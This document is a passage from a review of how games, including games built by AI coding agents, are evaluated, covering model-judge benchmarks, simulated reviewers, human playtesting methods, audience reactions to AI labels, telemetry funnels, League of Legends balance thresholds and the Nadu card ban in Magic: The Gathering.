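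GameCraft-Bench's judge, GPT-5.5, gave almost the same scores when Luo and colleagues ran it ten times on the same evidence. Repetition cannot reveal a consistent bias, so they also compared its scores with people's on a small set of games from three genres. The judge's scores averaged 26.0 out of 100, compared with 22.7 for people. It scored the amount of content and the art and presentation about 5 to 6 points higher than people did, and scored whether players could tell what was happening on the screen about 6 points lower. Content and art make up 70% of the total score, so the higher scores there affect the total most. In idle games, which mostly run by themselves, the judge's total was almost 9 points higher than people's.

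In *From Code to Playable Systems*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) did not let the coding agent choose how to demonstrate its game. Their benchmark, CEGame-Bench, has 50 tasks across five game engines, which are toolkits for building games. Each game must report facts about its state as it runs, such as how many dashes the player has left. For example, the evaluator presses the dash button and checks that the number has fallen. It also compares the report with another source, such as the picture on the screen. It then tries to play the whole game to the end with ordinary controls.

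To test this evaluator, Dong and colleagues made four damaged copies of a working game for each task, each with a fault in compilation, feedback, a transition between states or saved progress. The evaluator detected all 200 damaged copies. It also gave similar scores to two working versions of each game that differed in internal structure, so it was not rewarding one way of writing the code. These results are strong for known kinds of fault, but the tests did not measure how many unexpected faults the evaluator would miss.

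The coding agents usually delivered projects that started correctly, but the evaluator reached the ending in only 16% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65.0 out of 90 points for working functions, and no other combination of model and software scored above 41.0. Games that engineers had built with the help of coding agents averaged 87.3, so the tasks were achievable. Most agents stopped before their time ran out, and none spent more than 13.3% of its steps playing or looking at its game. When Dong and colleagues gave three models a procedure for testing the requirements through play and repairing what failed, their scores rose by 14.1 to 24.3 points on a set of hard games.

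Some behaviour appears in a recording only if somebody provokes it. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied characters run by language models and by simple rules in a life-simulation game about a family of five. Designers had written 32 expectations about behaviour such as keeping promises and handling conflict. One model judge read the log of a session, and a second could also search the log. A third joined the game as a family member and set up the situations it needed, for example by asking another character to fetch a coffee and checking whether the character did so.

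All three judges used the same model. Of the 144 cases that people had marked as failures, the judge that only read the log identified 12, the one that could search it identified 46, and the one that joined the family identified 87. For expectations about conflict, the judge that joined the family matched the human verdict 96% of the time, compared with 17% for each of the others, because ordinary sessions seldom contained an argument. It still missed 40% of the failures overall and matched people on only a third of the expectations about memory. A supervisor who reads an agent's clean test logs should therefore first ask whether the test created the conditions for a failure.

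### Do people enjoy the same games?

The work described so far tests whether a game does what its description requires. PlaytestArena deliberately removed questions about feeling from its rubric, and Luo and colleagues state that GameCraft-Bench does not measure whether a game is fun. Dong and colleagues also leave out enjoyment. They compared their model judge with human raters only on the games' appearance, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with people's.

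*Movie2Game-Bench* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison on players' experience. It had 14 models, acting as coding agents, turn 22 films into browser games. Three model players then explored each game through the screen for up to 400 steps and rated it from 1 to 5 on 24 questionnaire items, which covered matters such as controls, pacing, fairness, story and emotional engagement. The benchmark converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

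Ten people also played 100 of these games, one person per game, and filled in the same questionnaire without seeing the models' scores or knowing which model had made the game. Their scores averaged 36.6.

| Model player | Average score | Difference from people | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.8 | +1.2 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.1 | +11.5 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.2 | +20.6 | 0.61 |
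| Average of all three | 47.7 | +11.1 | 0.60 |

Of the three models, the one with the most accurate average score was the worst at telling better games from worse ones, and the one that gave the highest scores was the best at it. The intervals around these correlations overlap, so the order could change in a larger sample. Still, the pattern suggests that average score is a poor basis for choosing a judge, because a supervisor can subtract a constant 20-point overestimate but can't repair a poor ranking.

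If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.60 means that the model players put two randomly chosen games in the same order as people about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for discarding the worst of a large batch, but it is weak support for choosing between two promising versions of one game, which are likely to be much closer in quality than two random games.

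How good 0.60 is depends on how well people agree with each other, which the study cannot measure because only one person played each game. In the Mario ratings that Summerville and colleagues analysed, two people's enjoyment scores correlated at 0.45, which would limit even a perfect judge to a correlation of about 0.67. If people disagree as much about these film games, the model players are close to the limit. But if two people's scores would correlate at 0.8, the limit would be 0.89 and the models would be well below it. Having two people play each of 50 games would have helped to measure this agreement for the same effort.

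The total also mixes enjoyment with function. Several items concern controls, clarity and technical stability, and both people and models will mark down a game that barely works, so part of the correlation may come from broken games. The questionnaire also has a separate rating of overall enjoyment, but Xie and colleagues left it out of the total and report no comparison for it. The models' scores were closest to people's on learning and controlling the game, where they were 3.7 points higher. On content and presentation they were 14.2 points higher, which fits the leniency that Luo and colleagues found in their judge.

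For another check in the study, two models judged how faithfully each game used its film, and their scores correlated at 0.91. This shows that the procedure is consistent, but two models can make the same mistake, and nobody compared these judgements with people's. Three of the 14 models that built games also served as the model players, so some playtesting scores came from a model rating its own work.

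In *GameXpert-Bench* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), fifteen models each built 97 browser games. An automated evaluator scored how much of the required and additional content worked, while people rated the games' looks and the experience of playing them. Averaged over all of each model's games, the automated and human scores had a correlation of 0.90.

That figure describes differences between models, and it depends heavily on the few at the top and bottom. Among the ten models ranked fifth to fourteenth, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.3 between the automated result and people's ratings of the experience. As with the Mario levels, the narrower range explains part of the drop, and ten models are too few to give a precise value. The weaker correlation still matters because a developer usually has to choose between similar candidates. The study also doesn't report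 how well the automated score picks the more enjoyable of two individual games.

Automated scores and players' ratings can diverge, even between models in the same family. From Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5, the automated score for additional content rose by 22.4 points and the score for required content by 10.0, while people's ratings of the experience rose by 0.4. The newer model put far more working features into its games, but players barely noticed a difference in how the games felt to play. A generator that learned from the automated score alone would be rewarded for adding more features.

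### Balance remains largely untested

A rubric can require enemies to become stronger in each wave, but a judge that plays for ten minutes cannot tell whether one strategy will dominate after a month. The main benchmarks barely test this. CEGame-Bench covers only single-player games, and GameCraft-Bench leaves out multiplayer systems.

*RuleSmith* (2026) uses language-model agents to balance a strategy game between an Empire and a group of Nomads. The agents play both sides, and the system adjusts the rules based on the results. As a check, three of the study's authors played 120 games against the agents under the adjusted rules. They won 91.7% against a small model and 80.0% against a larger one. Most of the agents' wins came in a person's first few games, before they had paid attention to how the scoring worked.

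Rules that balance the game for such weak players may not balance it for people. AlphaZero's chess games showed how much a measure of balance can change with the strength of play. In a further 60 games between people, one side won 53.3%, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 65%, which is compatible with good balance and with a serious advantage for either side. All the players had also helped to write the study, so they were not typical of the public.

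Fixing this by playing many more games would be expensive. Play2Code cost about $5 more per game than OpenGame and ran a little over three rounds of play, which suggests very roughly $1.50 per session. At that price, the 2,400 games needed to measure a single win rate to within 2 percentage points would cost about $3,600. A search program or a small trained agent can play them for almost nothing. Language-model agents are better suited to reading the rules, suggesting strategies that might be too strong and explaining what went wrong in a few games, while a cheaper program plays the thousands of matches.

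### Simulated communities

A game's success depends on many different people and on what they tell each other, so some researchers simulate a whole audience. Park and colleagues introduced the idea for online communities in *Social Simulacra* (2022). A designer describes a planned community's purpose, rules and potential members, and a language model writes posts and replies the community might produce. The designer can then revise the rules before real people join. Readers often could not tell the generated conversations from those of a real community. *Generative Agents* (2023) placed characters run by a language model in a small simulated world, where they talked and acted believably.

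Simulated users can behave believably without predicting what real users will do. A community of them might argue convincingly about the wrong subjects, and its designer would have no way to notice. Ryu and colleagues cite recent reviews that identify validation, rather than believability, as the main obstacle for simulated societies.

Researchers can test such predictions on board games, because players have already published large numbers of ratings. In *MeepleLM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,727 rulebooks and about 150,000 reviews. They sorted the reviewers into five types by taste, including one that values a good story and another that values a fair, well-constructed system. A single simulated reviewer would miss divisions like the one over the adventure game Talisman, which story lovers rated 7.1 on average and system lovers 3.4.

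For each of 207 games outside its training set, MeepleLM read the rules and wrote 100 reviews with ratings, in the voices of the different player types. It reproduced the spread of real ratings well, while general-purpose models clustered around safe scores and missed the low ratings from unhappy players. The distance between the simulated and real rating distributions was 0.22 for MeepleLM and 0.95 for GPT-5.1, where zero is a perfect match.

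Predicting which games people would prefer was much harder. MeepleLM's ranking of the games had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.28 with the real ranking, and GPT-5.1's had 0.26. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so MeepleLM ordered about 64% of pairs correctly and GPT-5.1 about 63%. Training on 150,000 reviews made the simulated crowd's mix of opinions far more realistic but hardly improved predictions of which games people would prefer.

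In a blind test, ten participants nevertheless preferred MeepleLM's simulated reviews to GPT-5.1's about three times out of four, and many praised their authenticity. MeepleLM's reviews also mentioned about 70% of the distinct opinions that real players had expressed, compared with 63% for GPT-5.1's. A designer could reasonably use them as a list of complaints to look into, but should put little trust in their ratings.

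Even these results depended on information that a new game lacks, because Li and colleagues matched the mix of reviewer types to the people who had really reviewed each game. When they removed the types, $\tau$ fell to 0.13. The maker of an unreleased game would have to guess who its players will be, and the simulation's accuracy would depend partly on that guess.

MeepleLM's simulated reviewers also never play the game or meet each other. They cannot discover that one card wins every match, copy a deck from a friend or stop playing because everyone else uses the same trick. A simulated community would have to reproduce both these discoveries and the speed at which they spread to predict a metagame, and realistic reviews don't show that it can do either.

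Researchers could test this by giving a simulated community the launch version of a real game and comparing the community's favourite strategies, week by week, with those in the game's public match records. A famous older game would make a poor test, because the model's training data probably includes accounts of which decks won. The game would have to be newer than that data, or obscure enough that nobody had written about it, and its developer would have to release the match records.

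## Small playtests with people

People who have just played a game can report how it felt, which can only be estimated with a simulated reviewer. Studios run playtests with anywhere from a handful of people to a few hundred, depending on what they want to learn. In the smallest tests, a researcher watches each player closely to see what goes wrong. With dozens or hundreds of players, the researcher asks everyone the same questions to learn how much they like the game. In Microsoft's version of the larger test, described by Davis, Steury and Pagulayan in 2005, people played in a controlled setting and answered a survey there. The three explain that this design addresses weaknesses in other methods. Watching people is the best way to detect problems, but the groups are usually too small to represent the wider public, and surveys and focus groups often collect opinions long after people have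 played.

### Fixing the game between one player and the next

A usability test traditionally ends with a list of problems, many of which nobody fixes. In 2002, five Microsoft employees, including Michael Medlock and Dennis Wixon, presented a paper explaining why. According to Concordia Online's *Software Development, Rapid Iteration and the RITE Method*, the people in charge may doubt that a problem is real or prefer to spend the time on new features. The 2002 paper proposed the rapid iterative testing and evaluation (RITE) method, which makes repairs part of the test.

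The team first agrees on what every player must be able to do, such as moving a unit or finding the next objective. One person then plays while thinking aloud, and someone with the authority to change the game watches. After the session, if a problem has an obvious cause and a quick repair, a developer changes the game before the next person plays. If the repair will take longer, the team starts on it at once and later players test the result. If nobody understands the cause, the team watches more people before changing anything. The team repeats this process until new players get through without trouble, usually within days. According to UX Magazine's *The RITE Way to Prototype*, a problem that only one or two people have met is enough to start a redesign.

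Wixon's team used RITE on the tutorial of Age of Empires II, a strategy game. The computer science magazine cs4fn points out that early repairs let later players reach problems that the first fault had hidden, because someone who cannot follow the first instruction never gets to the fifth. The finished tutorial won awards and praise from players. But this was a single case, and nobody built a second tutorial in the ordinary way for comparison.

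In *The Rapid Iterative Test and Evaluation Method* (RITE), Medlock, Wixon and colleagues ask whether a business should reward someone who has identified every possible problem or someone who has fixed many of the most likely ones. The second person is more useful to a studio with a deadline, but RITE gives only weak evidence that a particular repair worked. If a confusing menu stops 30% of players, there is a 17% chance that five players in a row will get past it even if the repair did nothing ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$). That chance falls below 5% only with nine players in a row.

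Changing a game after watching one player works better for fixing confusion than for adjusting difficulty. Rewording an instruction that puzzled one player rarely hurts anyone else, but weakening an enemy because one player died may make the game dull for the next ten.

A coding agent can make many repairs before the next tester starts, which removes the delay that left many known problems in products. But it may also rewrite parts of the game that earlier testers had approved. A supervisor who uses RITE with an agent should limit each change to the observed fault, then rerun the earlier tasks.

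### What happened, and why

Watching people play does not scale well, and observers can misread what they see, so studios began to log play automatically. Intelligent Artifice's *Gameplay metrics* (2015) quotes a 1999 account of how the makers of the shooter Half-Life recorded each tester's position, health, weapons and deaths, then graphed several sessions together. They looked for places where players went too long without a fight, which they considered boring, or spent too long with full health, which they considered too easy.

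Those labels were guesses about how players felt. A long quiet stretch might bore people or build suspense. In slides on its own playtests, Valve (2009), the company that made Half-Life, says logged statistics are objective and easy to compare, but warns that they miss nuance and that averages hide extreme cases.

Kim and colleagues (2008) and *TRUE Instrumentation* (Schuh, Gunn and colleagues, 2008) describe Microsoft's Tracking Real-Time User Experience (TRUE) system. The game logs events with their context, such as where a player died and which enemy killed them. Players also periodically answer a short question, such as how hard the last few minutes were. Researchers can then match each answer to what the player had just done and watch a recording of that moment.

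Microsoft's researchers used TRUE on the shooters Halo 2 and Halo 3. To see why they wanted both kinds of data, suppose 25 people play a Halo mission and die 90 times in one fight, but only about 20 times in each of the fights around it. The log shows where deaths spike, but the designers may have intended a hard fight. If most players say it was tough but fair, the designers can leave it alone. If they say they had no idea what killed them, and the recordings show grenades arriving from behind, adding a warning sound may be better than weakening the enemies. A second test should then show fewer deaths without many more players calling the fight too easy.

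Sometimes a playtest's logs are enough to reveal a problem. During a public test of Halo 5's multiplayer mode, players seemed to be winning a supposedly rare medal every few minutes. Microsoft's *The high-tech research behind making Halo 5* explains that the makers spotted the pattern with tools for analysing live data, then found the glitch that caused it. The designers already knew how rare the medal should be, so they didn't need to ask players how they felt about it.

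Playtesters' answers can also mislead when the questions ask them to predict their own feelings. A study before the release of Halo 2 predicted that players would dislike its new matchmaking system, which chooses opponents for online games. In Polygon's *The time I tried to ruin Halo 2*, John Hopson, then a user researcher at Microsoft, recalls that players loved it and calls the study the biggest "miss" of his career. He blames the researchers for asking participants to guess how they would feel in a hypothetical situation, which people do badly, and then trusting the guesses. Asking playtesters whether they would still enjoy a game next month has the same problem, while asking about the fight they have just finished avoids it.

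### Questionnaires for enjoyment

A single question about fun is quick to answer but gives a designer little to act on. Researchers have therefore developed longer questionnaires that divide the experience into parts, called constructs, and measure each by asking players whether they agree with several statements.

| Questionnaire | Sample constructs |
|---|---|
| Game Experience Questionnaire (GEQ) | Immersion, flow, competence, tension, challenge, positive and negative feelings |
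| Player Experience of Need Satisfaction (PENS) | Competence, autonomy, relatedness to others, intuitive controls, presence |
| Game User Experience Satisfaction Scale (GUESS) | Usability, narrative, visual and audio aesthetics, creative freedom |
| Player Experience Inventory (PXI) | Ease of control, progress feedback, challenge, mastery, curiosity, meaning |

Validating a questionnaire means checking that it measures what its makers intended. A player should give similar answers to statements about the same construct. If answers to statements about different constructs all rise and fall together, the questionnaire is measuring fewer constructs than intended.

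The GEQ became popular before anyone had published such a check. Its developers never released their full validation results, according to *GEQ*, an online guide to the questionnaire. In *Systematic Review and Validation of the Game Experience Questionnaire (GEQ)*, Law, Brühlmann and Mekler (2018) reviewed 73 publications that used the questionnaire and found that they reported its statistical properties inconsistently. Misleading citations were also common, including about where the questionnaire came from and how many items it had. Two studies that reported "GEQ scores" might therefore have used different questions.

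Johnson, Gardner and Perry tested the GEQ and PENS together in 2018. Their results favoured five constructs for the GEQ instead of seven, with tension and challenge combined. This is a serious loss for designers, because good games are often challenging but annoyance seldom improves a game. In PENS, competence merged with intuitive controls. A low score on the merged construct could mean that players found the game too hard or that they couldn't work the controls, which are problems that need different fixes.

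Vanden Abeele, Spiel and colleagues (2020) developed and validated the PXI as an alternative. It has ten constructs, five about how the game functions and five about the player's emotional experience. This division is meant to help designers trace a feeling to its cause. If players report little mastery and also rate progress feedback poorly, the designer might first make that feedback clearer. The ratings only suggest a connection, so the designer has to test again after the change.

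Long questionnaires are poorly suited to short playtests. In *Playing the Imitation Game*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) had players rate single Super Mario Bros. and Sokoban levels, for which questions about story or sound made no sense. They used one statement each for fun, challenge, frustration, surprise and design, such as "It was fun to play." This is practical, but with only one statement about fun, researchers can't check whether a player's answers about it are consistent.

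A playtest needs enough players even when its questionnaire is good. The fun ratings in that study had a standard deviation of about 1.3 on a five-point scale. With the same spread, the average rating from 25 players has a margin of error of about half a point either way, and with 100 players the margin is about a quarter of a point. Testers need about 106 players per version for an 80% chance of detecting a real half-point difference between two versions. A test with 20 people can reveal an instruction that everybody misreads, but it usually can't show which of two decent versions is more fun.

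### People playing games that AI designed

Some faults of AI-made games are easiest to understand from what players say. *Large Language Models in Game Development* (2026) reports what people thought of two games in which a language model generates content during play. The generated content affected players' progress, so they considered the game unfair when the model got something wrong, whereas a log would show only that they had given the wrong answer. One participant worried that players would stop learning because "they're just trying to figure out how the AI thinks".

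*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), the largest recent experiment, measured how much people would pay for games. In it, 296 people each designed three small computer games with a coding agent. Each game started from a plain black-and-white original, such as a falling-blocks game. The designers could ask for three rounds of changes and had to play the current version before each request. Another 180 people with jobs in creative industries did the same task. For the AI-designed games, a language model wrote one short paragraph describing a better game, and the same coding agent built it without testing or revision.

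Participants then tried games and stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play each one for at least a minute instead of its plain original. A computer drew a random price, and they bought the game at that price if it was below their stated maximum. They had no reason to misstate that maximum because it affected only whether they bought the game, not the price they paid. The stated maximum averaged $0.47 for AI-designed games and $0.37 for human-designed ones. A separate group of 549 people rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished than those by either amateurs or professionals.

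The people's games had gone through something like RITE with a single tester, while the AI's had gone through no testing. The experiment never compared the same design with and without revisions, so it doesn't show that testing is worthless. The AI also probably started from a more developed idea, since its descriptions averaged 235 words, compared with 89 per game for the professionals' combined requests and 60 for the amateurs'.

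It also gives a good reason not to let designers judge their own work. Amateurs expected others to offer $0.52 for their games but were offered $0.37, while professionals expected $0.55 and were offered $0.35. Both groups predicted their games would beat the AI's, but changed their minds after reading the AI's idea.

The separate group gave 2,196 ratings to a pool of 1,188 games, fewer than two per game. Spreading ratings this thinly is a sensible way to compare generators, because the quirks of individual games and raters average out. But it gives almost no information about any particular game, so a supervisor who has to approve one would need many more people to play it. Playing for only a minute also favors games that make a striking first impression over those whose strengths take an hour to appear.

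### Does knowing that AI made a game change the rating?

Conlon and Schwardmann also told some participants, chosen at random, who had designed each game. The label made no measurable difference. Across the studies, people offered 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games when they did not know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. The reported p-value of 0.79 implies a 95% interval for the label's effect that runs from reducing the AI's lead by about 7 cents to increasing it by about 5. A large reduction is therefore unlikely, but one big enough to cancel the lead remains possible.

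The label also made a narrower distinction than the labels players see in shops. A coding agent had written every game, so participants were choosing between games made by an AI alone and games made by a person working with an AI, and they saw no game labelled as free of AI.

Bazzaz and Cooper found a much stronger connection between beliefs and ratings. They had 142 people each play six levels and guess whether a human or a generator had designed each one. Across the study, half the levels came from each source. Players guessed correctly 53% of the time, not reliably better than chance. Levels they believed were human-made averaged 3.72 out of 5 for fun, while those they believed were AI-made averaged 2.92. Who had actually designed a level had no significant effect on its rating.

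Because players formed these beliefs themselves, it is unclear whether they enjoyed a level less because they thought AI had made it, or attributed it to AI because they had not enjoyed it. Their comments also show that the same feature could lead to opposite conclusions. One level had an enemy right beside the starting point, and one player concluded that no human would ever do that, while another took it for a human joke.

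Assigning labels at random separates the two explanations. Todasco and Cesare (2026) did this with stories in *Know Your Author*, and their result was closer to Conlon and Schwardmann's. They gave 254 people a story of about 200 words labelled as human-written, AI-written or neither. The labels had no reliable effect on readers' enjoyment, their ratings of creativity and originality, or their willingness to recommend the story, but readers assumed that the "human" version had taken far longer to write. People with a better opinion of AI were more willing to recommend stories with the AI label.

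Reviewers on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, seem far less forgiving. Since January 2024, Steam has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) compared 166,745 reviews of games with that disclosure to 341,447 reviews of games tagged as procedurally generated, an older and widely accepted technique. Reviewers recommended the games with the AI disclosure 68.4% of the time and the games tagged as procedurally generated 86.3% of the time.

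Much of that 18-point gap may have little to do with the AI label. The disclosed games were cheaper and more often free, and a low budget can hurt a game in many ways. Among paid games, the recommendation rate was 78.9% for disclosed games and 86.9% for the others. Among free games, the rates were 50.1% and 83.1%. Only 4.7% of reviews of the disclosed games mentioned AI, and 49.5% of those recommended the game. Leaving out the reviews that mentioned AI would raise the disclosed games' overall rate from 68.4% to about 69.3%. Explicit complaints therefore explain very little of the gap, though some reviewers surely disliked the AI without naming it.

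Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, searched negative reviews for words linked to criticism of AI. The rate was 22.3% for games labelled as using AI and 17.2% for others. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the second group had only 19 games. The list also included "lazy" and "soulless", which reviewers use whether or not a game was made with AI.

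Some players wrote in Steam reviews that they had enjoyed a game but voted against it to discourage developers from replacing artists with AI, a motive that a private purchase cannot reveal. A supervisor who wants to know whether a design works should therefore hide its origin from testers. To predict public reviews, the supervisor should show a random half of the testers the label that customers will see, and ask testers both whether they enjoyed the game and whether they would recommend it.

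### Who volunteers, and what a short session leaves out

People who agree to test games are seldom typical customers. About 84% of the first group in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment played video games at least once a month, and the group was younger and better educated than the US population. A studio that recruits from its own fans will get players with even more experience, who may easily finish a tutorial that a newcomer could not. Recruiting newcomers and regular players as separate groups works better than averaging their results, because the two groups usually need different changes.

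Players' expectations can also change their experience. Bazzaz and Cooper describe an experiment in which Denisova and Cairns falsely told players that a game adapted its difficulty to them. The players reported more immersion and enjoyment. An attempt to replicate this kind of effect found none, so its size is uncertain. A studio comparing two versions should still describe both in the same words and never tell testers which one is new, since this takes no extra work.

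Being observed mainly affects how long people keep playing. A paid tester with a researcher in the room will probably finish a dull level that they would abandon at home. Testers may also be more polite about a game when its designer is listening. Thinking aloud slows people down, so it is a poor way to measure the difficulty of anything that needs quick reactions.

Time is a harder limit. Brode gives the example of a Hearthstone deck that worked well only after 50 games of practice. At ten minutes a game, giving 30 testers that much practice would take 250 hours of play, and each would still be learning from only 29 other people. Small playtests therefore reveal little about late-game balance, expert tactics, the spread of copied strategies, or the boredom that sets in after a few weeks. A studio can invite the same people back every week for a month, but returning testers can no longer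 show where a newcomer gets lost.

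## Telemetry and failures after release

After release, a popular game's telemetry records the behavior of far more players than any studio could recruit for a playtest, so sampling error matters much less. But these players are not in an experiment, so their choices about what to play, whom to copy and when to leave affect every comparison an analyst draws from the records.

### Event logs and funnels

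An event log is a table with one row for each thing that happens. A row usually holds the time, a number identifying the player, the game's version, the event's name and details such as the level and the player's remaining health. The platform's software records some events automatically, and developers write others into the game. In 80 Level's *Playgama Sandbox Creates a Faster Route From Prototype to Players* (2026), Dmitry Kachmar, founder of the browser-game platform Playgama, gives two examples of events that developers add: which upgrade players pick first, and where they get stuck on level five.

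Analysts most commonly read such a log as a funnel. They list the steps that every new player should pass and count how many people reach each one. Here is a made-up example for 1,000 new players.

| Step | Players who reach it | Lost since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Open the game | 1,000 | |
| Start the tutorial | 900 | 10% |
| Finish the tutorial | 630 | 30% |
| Finish level 1 | 567 | 10% |
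| Finish level 2 | 510 | 10% |

The tutorial loses three times as large a share of players as any other step. With 900 people starting it, the margin of error is only about 3 percentage points, so the designer can be confident that the loss is real. The funnel does not show why it happens, though. The tutorial may be confusing or too long, or the game may crash before it can record that the player finished. Splitting the table by device can help distinguish these causes. If a quarter of the players use one brand of phone, and the tutorial loses 60% of them but only 20% of everyone else, a crash is the likely cause.

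A repair can also improve one step but make later ones worse. If the designer deleted the tutorial, no players would quit during it, but more might give up on level 2 because they never learned to jump. The designer should therefore check whether more players reach the end of the funnel after a change, as well as whether fewer leave at the changed step.

AI agents now do some of this work. Playgama suggests asking an agent to study a game's last seven days of sessions, find where players quit most often, and then add events for the tutorial and for the start, win and failure of each level. The agent's first answer may be crude because it has to rely on the events the game already records. If the agent also publishes a new version every night, seven days of sessions will cover seven versions. Ignoring the version number averages them together, but separating them may leave too few players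 for each.

Small audiences limit telemetry. Yandex, which runs another platform for browser games, scores games from 0 to 100 using measures such as time per player, daily audience and return rate. It calculates the score about two weeks after publication and doesn't score games whose daily audience is too small.

### Riot's limits for win rates

In competitive games, designers also track how often each option wins and how often people choose it. League of Legends, made by Riot Games, is an online game between two teams of five. Each player controls one champion, a character with its own abilities, and before the match players can ban champions they don't want to face. */dev* (2019), a post on Riot's developer blog, sets out when a champion counts as too strong or too weak. Until then, Riot had roughly balanced the game for experienced players but had often made exceptions. It wanted players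 to be able to hold its balance team to a consistent standard.

The framework divides players into four groups. "Presence" in the table is the share of games in which somebody picks or bans the champion.

| Group | Players | Too strong | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Everyone below the top 10% | Win rate above 54.5%, or above 52.5% if the ban rate is very high | Win rate below 49% |
| Skilled | The top 10%, except the elite | Win rate above 54%, or above 52% if the ban rate is very high | Win rate below 49% |
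| Elite | The top 0.1% | Ban rate above 45% | Presence below 5% |
| Professional | Five leading leagues | Presence above 90% on one version, or 80% on consecutive versions | Presence below 5% |

For average players, the upper limit on a champion's win rate is 54.5% if its ban rate is no higher than the average of about 7%. The limit drops to 52.5% at five times that ban rate. If it falls evenly in between, a champion that players ban in 21% of games counts as too strong at 53.5%. Riot treats bans as evidence of strength, but people also ban champions they find annoying, so the rule's measure of strength partly reflects dislike.

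Riot weakens a champion if it is too strong in any one of the four player groups, but strengthens it only if it is too weak in all four. Riot does this so that every champion works for at least one group without spoiling the game for another.

An overall win rate would hide many of these problems. Suppose a champion wins 49% of its games among average players and 57% among the top 10%. If everyone plays equally often, its overall win rate is $0.9 \times 49\% + 0.1 \times 57\% = 49.8\%$, which looks almost even. But its win rate among the top 10% is still three points over the limit for that group.

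The groups also need different measures. Riot ignores pick rates at most levels because champions such as Yasuo and Lee Sin are popular with ordinary players whatever their strength. It trusts the choices of the best players more because they know the game so well. Riot Games' */dev* post on professional play explains that it has little alternative to relying on players' choices there, because each version of the game produces too few matches for reliable win rates. Presence avoids that problem, but it can mislead because professionals copy each other. Riot concedes that a champion nobody picks may only be unsuited to the current metagame, but it still treats that champion as too weak.

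A year later, another post in Riot Games' */dev* series reported that the elite group had mostly flagged champions that the professional group also flagged. Riot enlarged the elite group from the top 0.1% of players to the top 0.5% so that it could use win rates there as well. If the added players are equally active, this supplies five times as many games and cuts the margin of error by a little more than half. Riot also lowered the upper limits for average and skilled players by half a percentage point, because it had been strengthening more champions than it weakened. Measuring a win rate that precisely, to within half a point, takes about 38,000 games for each champion in each group.

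Riot also began to compare the change in win rate it had predicted for each adjustment with the change that followed. This is an easy way to check whether designers understand their own game, though other changes in the same version can affect the result.

By June 2020, 98% of the game's 148 champions were strong enough for at least one group of players. The share was 81% for average players, 87% for skilled players, 30% for the elite and 36% for professionals, so how many champions seemed usable depended heavily on whose games an analyst counted. Riot also reported that fewer champions crossed its limits in 2020 than in 2019. Because Riot was adjusting champions to keep them within those limits, this is good evidence that it could hit its targets, but weaker evidence that players found the game fairer. Some champions won only 52% or 53% of games and still caused concern because so many people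 picked or banned them.

Riot Games also considers popularity when deciding whether to weaken a champion. Its */dev* post on Wild Rift, the mobile version of League of Legends, says the team would probably weaken a champion with a 54% win rate if 5% of players picked it for a certain position, but would probably leave another alone at 55% if only 0.01% did. Hardly anyone meets the rarer champion, and a few specialists may account for most of its wins.

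New champions are exempt from the usual limits for about a month, because both their users and their opponents are still learning. Riot used to make them slightly too strong at release, to help people through this period. Since 2020, according to Riot Games' *Balance Blog Collection*, the company has aimed for their long-term strength from the start. A new champion's early win rate is still a poor guide to its later win rate. If a coding agent rewrote a game's characters every week, players would never finish learning them, so all the telemetry would come from people who were still learning.

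Designers sometimes have to act before the data show a problem. According to Blizzard's *24.2.2 Patch Notes*, Hearthstone's designers weakened a deck called Quest Hunter partly because they expected it to become powerful once they had weakened its rivals. Telemetry from the old version could not have shown whether this would happen.

### A Magic card that changed after testing

Limits on win rates catch faults that somebody has thought to measure. Famous failures show how other faults get past those limits. These failures are a poor sample for estimating how often releases go wrong, but designers have explained them in unusual detail.

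Nadu, Winged Wisdom was a creature card in Modern Horizons 3, a 2024 set for Magic: The Gathering. Michael Majors, the set's lead designer, describes the card's history in Wizards of the Coast's *On Banning Nadu, Winged Wisdom in Modern*. A small group of contractors and staff designers tested the set full-time, but for fewer weeks than an ordinary set. For nearly all of development, Nadu let its owner play certain cards at unusual times and gave them a card whenever an opponent targeted something they controlled. The testers thought it was useful but nothing special.

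After testing ended, other staff reviewed the set. Some worried about how the timing ability would play in Commander, a popular multiplayer format. Majors removed it and wrote a new ability to make the card attractive to Commander players. The new text rewarded Nadu's owner for targeting their own creatures as well. Magic already had cards, such as Shuko, that could target a creature repeatedly for free, and with one of them Nadu could let a player draw their entire deck. Majors and the last people to review the card missed this, and nobody playtested the final version.

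Players found the combination just by reading the card when Wizards previewed the set, before they could buy it. Thousands of readers who knew the older cards could spot what a handful of reviewers had missed, so a studio can learn about some faults from public discussion before it has any telemetry.

The combination's strength was not clear at first. The first decks were fragile or used Nadu as an afterthought, and Majors says that the card did not yet look strong enough to ban. The Pro Tour then gave the world's best players a large incentive to improve the deck. They replaced a weak card with a complicated loop that could overcome almost any defence. Nadu decks won 59% of their matches, and one of them won the tournament. Cards Realm reports that they took five of the top eight places.

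The deck did worse afterwards, partly because online Magic limits each player's time. The loop takes too many steps to be practical under that limit, so online players used a weaker version of the deck. Wizards would have underestimated the card if it had relied on online win rates alone. Win rates also don't show how long turns take, and one of the main complaints was that the winning turns were extremely long. Majors concluded that banning Shuko would leave other slow combinations, so Wizards banned Nadu.

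Wizards was slow to ban Nadu. It had promised not to change the Modern format in its announcement of 24 June, so that players could prepare for the Pro Tour. Draftsim (2024) quotes its later admission that the timing was poor. Wargamer's *Format-warping MTG card Nadu escapes emergency ban* reported that, despite pressure from players, Wizards then refused to act before its next scheduled announcement on 26 August. Wizards has since rearranged its announcement schedule around tournament seasons.

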